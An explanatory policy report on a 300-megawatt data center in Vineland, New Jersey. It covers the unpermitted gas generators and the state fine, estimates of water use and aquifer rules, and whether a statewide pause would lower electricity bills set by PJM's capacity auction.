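DataOne first planned to run the site on more than 30 gas engines of a kind common on cruise ships. It applied to the DEP for an air permit, and the DEP found multiple deficiencies in the application. DataOne withdrew the application in May 2026, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* (2026). The company's lawyer, Michael Fralinger, told the planning board that DataOne dropped the engines because of public outcry over their emissions, according to WHYY's *Vineland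 data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*, though the deficiencies may also have contributed.

DataOne proposed 300 megawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy in place of the engines. A fuel cell converts natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so it gives off far less NOx (nitrogen oxides, smog-forming gases that come from burning fuel). Bloom's largest installation so far, in South Korea, produces 80 megawatts. The plan in the Vineland Planning Board's *Special Meeting Planning Board Agenda* (2026) gave the fuel cells about 917,000 square feet over several levels, more than the 718,000 square feet for the data center itself. It also included a 1.5-million-gallon tank for liquefied natural gas in case the pipeline supply failed.

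Before the board voted, the city issued two stop-construction orders, alleging that DataOne had already started work on the tank and the fuel cells. One order stated that the city had "no prior approvals, plans or permits" for the Bloom units, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. DataOne replied that the orders concerned only "equipment placement work under the approved site plan." Ben Raabe, who runs a contracting company, told WHYY that large projects often start work before they have all their permits. This is sometimes legitimate, because cities issue permits in phases. But data center tenants sign leases that start on a fixed date, and some developers gamble that the remaining approvals will arrive before anyone notices.

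The board heard the application on August 5, in a theater the city chose because it expected a crowd. DataOne's witnesses and their cross-examination lasted until midnight, and no residents got to speak. The Vineland Planning Board's *Legal Notice* (2026) set the continuation for August 17. Residents spoke that night, and none of them spoke in favor, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*. The board approved the plan 8 to 1 shortly before midnight. Members in the majority argued that they should approve it because it needed no zoning exceptions. John Casadia, who had voted for the 2025 redesign, cast the only vote against it and asked for a "thorough investigation" of the environmental effects.

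The New Jersey Business & Industry Association testified that the state should welcome data centers that bring their own power and create jobs, McKillop reported, and argued that Vineland fit that description. DataOne promises more than 200 permanent jobs, although the estimate presented to the planning board in 2025 was 70 to 80. The company also says that generating its own power will spare other customers higher bills.

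Marisa Blackshire, a Bloom vice president, testified that the fuel cells' emissions are low enough to exempt them from needing an air permit. Casandia Bellevue, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, believes DataOne needs both a permit before construction and a certificate to operate. DataOne says it has the approvals it needs. Blackshire confirmed under cross-examination that the fuel cells would emit about 2.19 billion pounds (1.1 million tons) of carbon dioxide a year.

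### The generators

While the board was considering fuel cells, DataOne was already running the site on 62 gas generators, none of which had an air permit. Each generator was the size of a tractor-trailer, and they were about a mile from two schools.

Most of what the public knows about their history comes from a letter that DataOne later sent the DEP. Simon obtained the letter through a public records request (*REVEALED*, 2026). The table lists the dates from the letter alongside regulators' actions at the time.

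| Date | At the site | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First generators arrive | |
| October 2025 | 16 generators start running | |
| December 2025 | | DEP inspects the site and observes no generators |
| Early February 2026 | 16 more start | |
| March 2026 | | County health department cites DataOne for noise at night, according to a residents' lawsuit |
| May 2026 | DataOne withdraws its permit application for the permanent engines | |
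| June 2026 | All 62 have now run | |
| July 29, 2026 | Combined running time exceeds 46,000 hours | DEP inspects again and finds all 62 |
| September 22, 2026 | | DEP fines DataOne |

The DEP's account of December is hard to reconcile with the letter. The department wrote in its press release that the generators "were not observed," which Hayes took to mean that they were not there. But by DataOne's own account, 16 had been running for about two months. The inspectors may have seen only part of the site or come to check something else. The DEP declined to comment when Simon asked.

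The DEP had other reasons to look for generators. Until May, it had DataOne's application to burn gas at the same site. DataOne originally planned to draw only about five megawatts from the city's substation at first, so it needed another source for anything more. Neighbors had complained of a constant hum since November. The county health department received more than 100 noise complaints from March on, and many named generators as the likely cause. It is unclear how many of these complaints reached the DEP. Residents have filed a class-action lawsuit over the noise.

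The planning board knew that DataOne might use temporary generators, but probably didn't know how big they would be. In June 2025 the developer described small gas units that it could get quickly, and said four of them would produce one megawatt. Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry publication, calculated in *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026) that the 62 generators totaled nearly 123 megawatts. That is about two megawatts each, or eight times the size of the units in the minutes.

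The public found out from Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates climate issues, working with The Guardian. In August, its reporter Evan Simon flew a drone alongside the site with a thermal camera, which can distinguish running generators from idle ones by their heat. The footage showed at least 45 of the 62 generators running at that moment, but not how many hours they ran. Earlier thermal footage from a data company appeared to show 25 running in late June, so the drone had not just caught a brief test.

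Floodlight published its findings on August 27, four weeks after the DEP's inspectors saw the generators. Both planning board hearings took place in between, so the residents who spoke against the fuel cells had no public confirmation that the site was already running dozens of generators without permits.

### What the permit rules require

New Jersey's Air Pollution Control Act requires a company to get a permit before installing a generator of 37 kilowatts or more and a certificate to operate it, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). A two-megawatt generator is more than 50 times that threshold.

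New Jersey applies stricter rules to a "major source," which is a facility capable of emitting more than 25 tons of NOx a year, even if it emits less. Before construction starts, the owner must go through extensive environmental reviews, install the best available pollution controls and allow a period for public comment. DataOne did none of this for the generators and argued that they did not need permits. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight that state and federal law required a final permit before the generators arrived. The EPA left the matter to New Jersey.

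### How much did the generators emit?

Simon sent technical data on the generators to Buckheit and to Xiaomeng Jin, an environmental scientist at Rutgers University. Jin's best estimate was that the generators had emitted about 140 tons of NOx. She and Buckheit both concluded that the full set could emit more than 1,500 tons a year if it ran all the time.

These two estimates fit together:

- 140 tons is 280,000 pounds. Spread over 46,000 hours of running time, that is about six pounds per generator per hour.
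- 62 generators running every hour of the year would run for about 543,000 hours. At the same rate, they would emit about 1,650 tons.

The calculation assumes that the 140 tons and the 46,000 hours cover the same period. Simon gives an end date for the hours, the July inspection, but not for the tons. The periods probably match. But if Jin's estimate ran through to the fine in late September, and 45 generators ran nonstop after the inspection, the running time would more than double and the hourly rate would fall below three pounds. A full year's emissions would then be only about 720 tons, less than half of what the experts calculated.

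DataOne had 62 generators. At six pounds an hour, just one of them running all year would emit about 27 tons, which could have been enough to make the site a major source.

Some of the comparisons in the coverage could mislead. Jin's 140 tons would put DataOne among the state's five largest NOx emitters of 2025, but only 16 of the generators ran that year, so much of that pollution probably came in 2026. The 1,500 tons is a ceiling. It is nearly twice what Linden Cogeneration, the gas plant that emits the most NOx in New Jersey, is allowed to emit, and more than half of what the state's whole power sector emits, but DataOne came nowhere near it. Going by the dates in the company's letter, 46,000 hours is at most about a quarter of the time the generators could have run before the inspection.

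NOx can worsen asthma, and researchers have linked it to heart attacks and early death. Tiffany Leone-Vespa, who lives about a mile away with her children, asked Simon, "What health problems might I face in the future?" Neither estimate is enough to answer her question, because both are totals in tons. How much NOx the neighbors breathed also depends on the wind and the height of the exhaust.

### The fine and the 45 days

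On September 22 the DEP fined DataOne $1.07 million. Sherrill called the fine "the largest in state history," as quoted in *New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations* (2026). The DEP claimed only that the fine was the largest action the state had taken against a data center. The fine comes to about $17,000 per generator, or $23 for each hour of running time before the inspection.

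The DEP also ordered DataOne to get permits within 45 days or shut the generators down. It let them keep running in the meantime, according to *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026). That permission may have mattered more than the fine. If 45 generators ran around the clock for those 45 days, they would have emitted nearly 150 tons of NOx, slightly more than Jin's estimate for all earlier emissions. DataOne may have run fewer, since its past use was much lower. Buckheit suspected that the company was "breathing a sigh of relief." Matt Williams of Sustain South Jersey said that $1 million meant nothing to a company like DataOne and that it should have had to stop at once.

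Other groups were more positive. The *NJ LCV Statement on Sherrill Administration Enforcement Action Against Vineland Data Center* (2026) praised the fine as a "vital next step" and called for laws on siting, water and clean power, though it mistakenly described the generators as diesel. Ben Dziobek, whose network campaigns for town bans, told Hayes the fine was a step forward, but he would rather the violation had never happened. He asked the governor's office to actively monitor data center construction sites.

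DataOne said it disagreed with the DEP about the generators but would apply for the permits. It described the generators as temporary and said it was moving to "low-emission, quiet fuel cells." It did not respond to the emissions estimates. Microsoft had declined to comment in August. After the fine, it said that it expects its suppliers to obey the law and that it was working with DataOne to help the site switch to its permanent power supply. Nebius did not respond to Floodlight before the August article.

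The 45 days ended around November 6. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of whether the DEP issued permits or whether DataOne shut the generators down. DataOne could request an administrative hearing, and in September it would not say whether it planned to appeal. If the DEP treated the site as a major source, 45 days was very little time for the reviews and public comment that such a permit requires.

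### Missing rules or weak enforcement?

The generators mainly show weak enforcement. New Jersey already prohibited what DataOne did, so the state did not need three more years to write standards against it. An inspector who found the first 16 generators in December could have stopped the other 46 from running. Dziobek's request for active monitoring addresses this problem directly, and the state could grant it without a moratorium. A moratorium would also need inspectors, since a company that installs generators without permits might keep building during one.

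Supporters of a pause can reply that an agency that missed a power plant on one site is not ready to supervise several more. After the fine, Zack Mullock, then the district's Democratic candidate for Congress, told Hayes that he favored a statewide moratorium and that companies like DataOne "think they're untouchable." A pause would at least keep the number of sites down while the DEP hired and trained people. However, the petition asks for studies and standards during the three years and does not mention more inspectors.

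The things DataOne did with approval are better evidence that the rules have gaps. The planning board approved a gas power plant with more capacity than the city's own demand before the DEP had issued an air permit, and apparently without discussing the plant's emissions. In 2026, board members felt bound to approve a plan that met the zoning. If Bloom is right about the exemption, a facility can also emit 1.1 million tons of carbon dioxide a year without an air permit. About half of Vineland's residents live in census tracts that the DEP considers overburdened, but the data center's lots fall just outside them, according to the Pinelands Alliance.

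New rules could close these gaps. For example, the state could bar towns from issuing building permits for a data center until the DEP has approved its power supply. A pause would keep developers from getting approvals under the old rules while the state wrote the new ones.

A pause would have done less for Vineland itself. Construction began about a year before the petition, which does not say what should happen to half-built projects. A halt on approvals in the spring of 2026 might have blocked the August vote on the fuel cells that DataOne plans to use in place of the generators. A pause could therefore have kept the generators running longer, unless the order made an exception for cleaner equipment or the DEP shut the generators down.

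## How much water could new data centers take from South Jersey?

A 300-megawatt data center like the one in Vineland could use nearly 3 million gallons of water a day or only about 22,000, depending mostly on how it gets rid of heat. The Vineland center's developer expects to use the smaller amount. The larger amount would be about a third of what the city's water utility delivers.

### How the aquifer works

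The Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer consists mainly of sand and gravel, with some silt and clay. Most of it is unconfined, meaning no continuous layer of clay seals it from the surface. Rain soaks into it, and groundwater seeps out into streams and wetlands. *Simulated Effects of Groundwater Withdrawals from the Kirkwood-Cohansey Aquifer System* (Gordon and Buxton, 2018) reports that groundwater supplied about 87 percent of the Maurice River's flow at Norma, near Vineland, between 1932 and 1994.

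A well takes water that would otherwise have reached a stream or wetland. Pumping can dry out a wetland long before the aquifer is close to empty.

The U.S. Geological Survey, a federal science agency, pumped groundwater for five to ten days in three small Pinelands stream basins and measured nearby water levels. *Simulation of groundwater flow and hydrologic effects of groundwater withdrawals* (2012) reports that the water table under the wetlands fell by about 2 to 7 inches. The smallest stream, McDonalds Branch, lost 75 percent of its flow, but the pumping had no measurable effect on the two larger streams.

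The hydrologists then modeled long-term pumping at different shares of recharge, the water that soaks in and refills the aquifer. The table gives the largest effects they found in any of the three basins. The favorable layout used deep wells far from wetlands, and the unfavorable one used shallower wells close to them.

| Pumping as a share of recharge | Well layout | Wetland area where water fell more than 6 inches | Loss of groundwater flow to streams |
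|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Favorable | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| 5% | Unfavorable | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| 30% | Favorable | 70% | 30% |
| 30% | Unfavorable | 84% | 51% |

Careful placement helps a lot when pumping is light and much less when it is heavy.

To put these shares into gallons, suppose recharge is 15 inches a year, a round number for illustration. The largest of the three basins, Albertson Brook, covers about 20 square miles and would receive about 14 million gallons a day. A data center pumping 2.8 million gallons a day there would take about 20 percent of the recharge. One using 22,000 gallons a day would take less than 0.2 percent.

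Wells in and around Cumberland County already took about 21.7 billion gallons from the aquifer in 2008, according to Gordon and Buxton. Farm irrigation used about 49 percent, public water systems 36 percent, and industry and other users the rest.

### How data centers use water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. An evaporative cooling system removes the heat by letting warm water evaporate into moving air. The vapor leaves the site, and the minerals it leaves behind build up in the remaining water, so operators must regularly drain some of that water and replace it.

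A closed loop circulates the same liquid between the servers and outdoor equipment, where fans or refrigeration units cool it. The loop needs an initial fill and occasional top-ups. The fans and refrigeration units use electricity, especially in hot weather. For a 300-megawatt site, each additional 1 percent of demand is three megawatts, enough for about 2,400 households based on the comparison in the coalition's May letter.

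A data center with a "closed loop" can still consume water. The term may describe only the pipes that run past the servers, while a tower outside evaporates water to cool the liquid in those pipes. ANJEC advises local environmental commissions to verify that a proposed data center will use a closed loop, but the commissions should also ask how the loop gets rid of heat.

The heat a data center produces limits how much water it can evaporate for cooling. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.6 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 300-megawatt site running constantly uses 7.2 million kilowatt-hours a day, and removing all of that energy as heat by evaporation would take about 2.8 million gallons. If the operator also drains one gallon for every four that evaporate, the site needs about 3.5 million gallons a day. Actual use would usually be lower, because cold air can remove some of the heat in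 winter.

The next table compares this result with published estimates. The last column uses WHYY's figure for the water Vineland's utility delivers, more than 3 billion gallons a year, or about 8.2 million a day.

| Estimate | Gallons per day | Compared with Vineland's city supply |
|---|---|---|
| ANJEC, typical hyperscale center | 3 to 7 million | 37% to 85% |
| WHYY, upper figure for hyperscale centers | 5 million | 61% |
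| Evaporation alone at 300 MW, calculated above | 2.8 million | 34% |
| Pinelands Alliance, typical hyperscale center | 1 million | 12% |
| Vineland data center, engineer's estimate | 22,000 | 0.3% |

ANJEC's range is too high for a 100-megawatt site, which ANJEC also counts as hyperscale. Such a site could evaporate only about 900,000 gallons a day, close to the Alliance's typical figure. Three million gallons a day is believable for a site of about 300 megawatts that relies on evaporation, but seven million would require such a site to be about 600 megawatts.

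Vineland's is not the only low estimate. In WHYY's *How much water do data centers use?*, the developer of a large data center proposed in Delaware City says the center would use about 12.7 million gallons a year, or 35,000 a day, plus a one-time 600,000 gallons to fill its closed loop. The project's application to the state gave a range of 9.9 million to almost 20 million gallons a year. ANJEC warns that closed loops can lose a quarter of their water each month. At that rate, a 600,000-gallon loop would need 1.8 million gallons a year in top-ups. A 300-megawatt site cooled by evaporation could use more than that in a day.

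### What Vineland's developer has promised

DataOne at first said that its data center would produce water. At the January town hall, chief executive Beyney said that after an initial fill of millions of gallons, the site would not need water from the city or the aquifer except in extreme heat, the Pinelands Alliance reported. He expected the site to create 60 to 75 million gallons, according to the local outlet sjclimate.news.

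The water would have come from the exhaust of the gas engines. DataOne planned to condense the vapor that forms when natural gas burns. This was chemically possible because engines supplying 85 percent of a 300-megawatt site would produce roughly 200 million gallons of water as vapor each year, and the company needed to capture about a third of it. But the Alliance noted that nobody had tested this combination of technologies.

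In an environmental impact statement released on February 24, DataOne called its project a "net generator of water" and offered any surplus to the city. The Pinelands Alliance's April *Policy Notes* (2026) treated the plan as a possible model for other data centers and suggested that water might soon stop being a limiting resource for the industry.

DataOne then replaced the engines with fuel cells, which do not produce the exhaust it had planned to condense for water. The new design cools the site with more than 400 fans and, on very hot days, an evaporating mist. An engineer testified in August that the site would need about 8 million gallons a year from the city's supply, WHYY reported. The fuel cells would also need an unspecified amount of water at startup, which the site would reuse.

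The city's supply still comes from the aquifer, but 8 million gallons is less than 0.3 percent of what the utility delivers.

Misting would happen on the hottest days, when farmers irrigate and streams run low, so the site's water use on those days would be higher than the annual average. If the site used all 8 million gallons over 60 days, it would draw about 133,000 gallons a day, which is still under 2 percent of the city's average daily supply.

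A farmer named Atkinson worried that the project might force him to drill a deeper well and said nobody had answered his question, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount*. Based on the current estimate, the data center alone is unlikely to lower the water table much across the area. A well near one of the city's pumps could be at greater risk, as could all wells if the estimate is far too low.

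Within seven months, the estimate for DataOne's project changed from producing at least 60 million gallons of water a year to consuming 8 million. The latest figure comes from testimony. A withdrawal permit would make it a limit, but DataOne does not need one.

### Which permits apply

*Section 58:1A-7* of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2017) requires a permit from the DEP to divert more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The DEP must renew each permit when it expires and can add conditions. Under DEP guidance, anyone who pumps less than 100,000 gallons a day but has equipment that could pump more must register.

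The Delaware River Basin Commission (DRBC), an interstate agency that manages the river's water, also generally reviews withdrawals above 100,000 gallons a day. It has reported no applications for withdrawals directly related to data centers.

These thresholds are low enough to cover large evaporative cooling systems that use their own wells. By the arithmetic above, a site of about 11 megawatts could evaporate 100,000 gallons a day.

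The Pinelands Commission has a stricter rule for new or increased pumping from the Kirkwood-Cohansey within its boundary. It applies once an applicant's total reaches 50,000 gallons a day. Under New Jersey Administrative Code's *Section 7:50-6.86*, the applicant must meet several tests:

- No other water source is available or viable.
- The well is in a part of the Pinelands where the rule allows such pumping.
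- The new pumping, added to all existing net use in the watershed, stays within 20 percent of the "low flow margin," roughly the gap between a stream's normal dry-season flow and its flow in a severe drought.
- The water table falls no more than four inches at the nearest wetlands, and not at all in the most protected areas.

An applicant who would exceed the 20 percent limit can still pump if they permanently offset the water gallon for gallon, for example by fixing leaky pipes. The rule exempts farms, some sand mining and replacement wells. A sand mining company challenged the rule in court, and an appeals court upheld it in July 2026, according to *Why the Pinelands aquifer ruling matters* by Yeh (2026), the Alliance's policy director.

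The Pinelands rule already does some of what the petition asks for, because it counts everyone's net use in a watershed together. The Commission can also secure large cuts in pumping. According to a separate USGS study, Winslow Township agreed to pump 1.57 million gallons a day less from the aquifer after a sewage plant there stopped returning treated water to the ground. That is more than the Alliance's figure for a typical hyperscale center.

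But the rule leaves a large gap, because a data center can buy water from a town that has not used up its allocation, the amount its permit allows it to pump. The town needs no new permit if it stays within that amount, and the data center needs no direct approval from the DRBC. Pinelands Commission staff have told towns to weigh such requests carefully, because the towns may not get more water later. The Commission's agreements with some growth-area towns cap additional pumping, but they do not cover all of South Jersey.

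Yeh writes that the aquifer rule has "basically ruled out" data centers on the western side of the Pinelands. In its April notes, the Alliance says this only about sites that need a new well, and warns that a site could use municipal water instead.

The Vineland data center is outside the Pinelands and buys its water from the city, and its average use would be well below either threshold. The Pinelands Alliance's *Policy Notes* (2025) for October asks whether the DEP would work with the Commission to protect the aquifer if Vineland ever needed new wells. It compares this to Winslow, where the township nearly let a golf course double its water allocation from an overstressed watershed before the Alliance intervened.

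Unused pumping allocations could be a serious problem. Gordon and Buxton modeled what would happen if every permit holder pumped the full amount allowed. In the Cohansey River basin, west of Vineland, pumping would rise to about five times its 1998–2008 average. From the seventh year of the simulation on, groundwater flow to the river stayed below a standard drought benchmark in every month. Farms hold much of this unused allocation, and a data center could not simply take it over. Still, the result shows that regulators who approve withdrawals one at a time can allow more pumping than a river basin can sustain.

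### Could PFAS reach the aquifer?

The petition's other water concern is PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that it says data centers use. Some cooling systems contain fluorinated liquids that boil on hot chips and condense for reuse, and many of these liquids count as PFAS. Under broad definitions, so do some refrigerants and fire-suppression chemicals. But a closed cooling loop can run on water and corrosion inhibitors without PFAS, so the risk depends on the equipment.

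The petition also says that PFAS are "being fast-tracked for approval." In September 2025, the federal Environmental Protection Agency said it would prioritize reviews of new chemicals for data centers, a policy that is not limited to PFAS. Priority review can bring a decision sooner, but it does not guarantee approval. The Pinelands Preservation Alliance supports the claim with a link to a Grist article, whose headline says only that the policy could lead to new "forever chemicals."

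The petition cites no case of PFAS from a data center reaching groundwater. Concern about this is reasonable as a precaution, since a spill could easily soak into a sandy, unconfined aquifer. Flushing a cooling system could also send contaminants to a sewage plant. Casandia Bellevue, the Earthjustice lawyer, asked what would be in Vineland's used cooling water and where it would go. The state could require developers to name their coolants and test the water before discharging it, without first studying the aquifer for three years.

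### Would a three-year study help?

In July 2026, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality reported that the aquifers east of Richmond do not hold enough water for the large data centers developers want to build (Scott, 2026, *DEQ warns of data center impact on groundwater supply*). The finding does not apply to New Jersey, where the geology and permits are different. But a regional review like Virginia's can find a shortage that reviewing one well at a time could easily miss.

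New Jersey's research on the aquifer took much longer than three years. In 2001 the Legislature ordered a study of how to meet the region's water needs without damaging the Pinelands, and provided $5.5 million for it. The Pinelands Commission's *Kirkwood-Cohansey Project* describes the 12 studies that followed, on subjects from groundwater flow to frogs and cedar swamps. The Commission approved the work plan in 2003, and the main groundwater models came out in 2012. The Commission did not adopt the current pumping rule until December 2023.

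That work could speed up a data center study. The USGS hydrologists developed ways to apply their results elsewhere in the Pinelands, and Gordon and Buxton built a model that covers the Vineland area. The state's water supply plan also lists how much water remains in each watershed. Researchers could add the water use of several proposed data centers to these models and see which streams and wetlands it would harm.

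They lack good information about the data centers. They would need to know where developers want to build, how they plan to cool each site, which utilities would serve it and how much water it would use on the hottest days. The DRBC says the industry does not readily disclose its water sources, and the commission is compiling an inventory of current and proposed projects. The state's new reporting law should help with data centers that are already operating, but a forecast also requires the plans for future ones.

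The cooling method would probably affect water use more than the number of sites. Five data centers that each used as much water as the one in Vineland is expected to use would take a total of 40 million gallons a year, less than 0.2 percent of what wells in the Cumberland County study area pumped in 2008. Five 300-megawatt sites cooled entirely by evaporation would take about 5.1 billion gallons a year, nearly a quarter of the 2008 pumping.

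A study could determine how much water several data centers can together take from the same watershed, including water they buy from towns. Most permit reviews do not cover this. A moratorium would keep towns from committing their spare water to data centers before the study is finished. But the state could prevent most of the danger sooner by setting an enforceable limit on each site's water use, with a separate limit for hot days. Developers would then rely more on fans and refrigeration for cooling, which would use more electricity.

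## Would a pause in New Jersey lower electricity bills?

A pause in New Jersey alone would probably do little to lower electricity bills. Much of the recent increase comes from a regional price that the state shares with its neighbors, and most of the data centers pushing that price up are in other states. A pause could still spare customers some local costs, and it would do more if other states joined in.

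PJM, the regional grid operator, runs the wholesale power market for about 67 million people. They all draw on the same pool of power plants, so a new data center in Virginia can raise costs for a household in Newark. Much of that increase comes through PJM's capacity auction, in which PJM pays plant owners to have their plants ready in a future year. Customers pay separately for the electricity itself.

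### From the auction to the household bill

Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, explain how the auction works. They wrote the report for the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (BPU), which regulates the state's electricity, gas and water utilities. The main steps are these:

1. PJM forecasts the year's highest demand and adds a reserve, currently 20 percent. Every July it asks utilities which large new customers they expect, and it publishes the forecast the following January, according to Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*. Most planned data centers enter the forecast this way.
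2. Power plant owners offer their capacity at a price. Most existing plants have to take part, and PJM limits what owners with market power can ask.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same clearing price. A demand curve ties that price to how much supply PJM can get. The price is at its maximum when supply is below 99 percent of what PJM requires, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and zero at 106 percent.
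4. PJM charges each company that supplies retail customers the clearing price multiplied by its customers' share of the capacity.
5. The suppliers pass the cost on. Households that have not chosen their own supplier get Basic Generation Service, which utilities buy at a yearly auction that the BPU oversees. Capacity is one of the costs in the supply part of the bill.

PJM quotes the capacity price per megawatt-day, meaning the cost of keeping one megawatt available for one day. If a home uses three kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks, its capacity would cost about $30 a month at the latest price of $325, before some adjustments. At the price New Jersey paid for 2024/25, it would have cost about $5 a month.

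The table combines figures from Lahvis and colleagues with PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each delivery year runs from June through May.

| Delivery year | Price in New Jersey, per megawatt-day | PJM's estimate without the temporary cap | Total for all of PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $53.60 | No cap | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion |
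| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion |

The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. It has held bills down more than anything New Jersey could do about its own data centers. PJM estimates that July's auction would have cost $13.3 billion more without it. The cap also applies to the auction for 2029/30.

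Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025. The capacity price went up another 22 percent in June 2026 but barely changed in the next two auctions. Capacity costs will therefore stay high through at least May 2029 but will not jump again as they did in 2025.

Capacity prices explain only part of the recent rise in PJM's wholesale power costs. Those costs reached $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, Utility Dive reported. Lahvis and colleagues put capacity's share at 6.5 percent in 2024 and 15.8 percent in 2025. These figures imply that capacity accounted for about a third of the increase, although the higher capacity price applied for only seven months of 2025. The rest came from other wholesale costs, such as energy and transmission.

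### What the market monitor attributes to data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning each auction without them in the demand forecast. It then compares the result with what customers will actually pay.

Joseph Bowring, the company's president, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion, or 38 percent. He put their share of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent. For the home in the example above, 38 percent of the capacity charge is about $11 a month.

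Nearly all of the cost attributed to data centers comes from ones that do not exist yet. In the 2027/28 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026). About $6.2 billion of that was for centers that had not been built but might open in time, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. Customers are therefore paying now for forecast projects, some of which may never open.

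In the 2026/27 capacity auction, including the data centers raised the total cost by 82 percent but the amount of capacity by only 0.7 percent. Most of the extra money went to plants that would have been available anyway.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute this account in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blaming PJM's auction design and how it models supply and demand. They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells subscriptions to its own model of the grid. They spent six months reconstructing PJM's model and estimated that its errors had cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

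PJM's own records offer some support for their view. Starting with the 2025/26 auction, PJM changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity many of them could sell. The price jumped that same year. PJM blamed the shortfall in the 2027/28 auction on both the surge in data center demand and "the realities of global supply chain friction."

Both explanations can be true. When supply is tight, a small change in supply or demand can move the price a lot, so either fixing the model or removing the data centers might have saved billions. The savings would overlap, so they can't be added together. The monitor's method also assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centers, but some might have closed their plants after several years of low prices. The 38 percent is a reasonable estimate of what data center demand added to this auction,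 but bills would not necessarily have stayed that much lower permanently.

### How much of the demand is in New Jersey?

Abe Silverman, the Johns Hopkins energy researcher, thinks a moratorium would do less to lower bills in New Jersey than in New York, which has a one-year pause. New York has its own grid, so stopping data centers there directly reduces the demand its customers have to pay for. In New Jersey, he told Hayes, "most of the pricing impacts are actually coming from out of state." He named Virginia, Ohio and Indiana as the region's main data center states.

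The numbers support him. PJM (2026) measured data center demand at its July 2025 peak by utility zone:

| Zone | Main area | Data center demand | Share of PJM's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | Virginia | 5,563 MW | 68.1% |
| AEP | Ohio, Indiana and nearby states | 1,726 MW | 21.1% |
| ComEd | Northern Illinois | 623 MW | 7.6% |
| PSE&G | New Jersey | 255 MW | 3.1% |

PJM recorded no data center demand in the zone of Jersey Central Power & Light, the state's other large utility. PJM's figure for PSE&G is lower than the 394 megawatts in the coalition's May letter, perhaps because the letter adds up each center's own peak or includes smaller centers. Even at 394 megawatts, New Jersey's share would be under 5 percent. Data centers of all kinds in New Jersey used about 0.2 percent of the roughly 156,000 megawatts that PJM expected at its 2026 summer peak.

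New Jersey's share of future growth in demand also looks small. PJM attributes about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of peak growth it expects between 2024 and 2030 to data centers. It forecasts by utility zone, not by state, but the zones' growth rates show where it expects demand to rise. In its January forecast, PJM (2026) expected summer peak demand to grow by 3.6 percent a year for ten years across the region. It expected 1.0 percent a year for Jersey Central, 0.1 percent for Atlantic City Electric, whose zone includes Vineland, and 6.4 percent for PPL, a Pennsylvania utility.

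PJM groups New Jersey with the Philadelphia area and the Delmarva Peninsula, and expects the group's electricity demand to grow by 1.5 percent a year. If the group makes up about a fifth of PJM's demand today, it will account for about 8 percent of PJM's growth over the decade, and New Jersey for only part of that. The state's share of data center growth could be somewhat higher if its other electricity use shrinks.

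New Jersey cannot easily separate itself from this market the way New York does. In 2011 the Legislature tried to get 2,000 megawatts of new power plants built by guaranteeing their owners a fixed price for 15 years. Federal courts struck the program down because only the federal government can regulate wholesale prices. The state later considered leaving the capacity auction, but PJM's rules would have required it to at least limit its customers' right to choose an electricity supplier.

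### What would removing 300 megawatts do?

Removing a 300-megawatt data center that would have drawn all its power from the grid would not have changed the $325 price in PJM's July auction. PJM discounts the output of power plants for the risk that they fail, and by that accounting 300 megawatts of peak demand added about 282 megawatts to what it needed to buy. The auction came up 6,831 megawatts short, and without the data center it would still have been about 6,549 megawatts short.

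Other customers might even have paid slightly more. PJM was already buying everything that plants had offered below the cap, so the total cost would have stayed at $16.4 billion, and one fewer large customer would have shared it. The increase would have been about 6 cents on a $30 monthly charge.

A pause could stop several projects, but cutting forecast demand by 2,000 megawatts would still have left PJM almost 5,000 megawatts short. Judging from the demand curve, the price would have dropped below the cap only if forecast demand had been nearly 9,000 megawatts lower, which is more than all the data centers in PJM were using in July 2025. In January, PJM cut its demand forecast for 2028 by 4,414 megawatts from the previous year's version, but the price in the July auction still hit the cap.

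Removing the same 300 megawatts of demand would matter more if supply caught up with demand. In the steep middle of the curve, it could lower the price by about $20 per megawatt-day, or nearly $2 a month for the example home. This estimate is high because it assumes that no plant owner would respond to the lower price by offering less capacity. Customers in every PJM state would benefit from the reduction.

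### When could a pause reach the bill?

PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029. It scheduled the 2029/30 auction for December 2026 and the 2030/31 auction for May 2027. A pause that began in January 2027 could influence the May auction at the earliest, and the price from that auction takes effect in June 2030, after the three-year pause would have ended.

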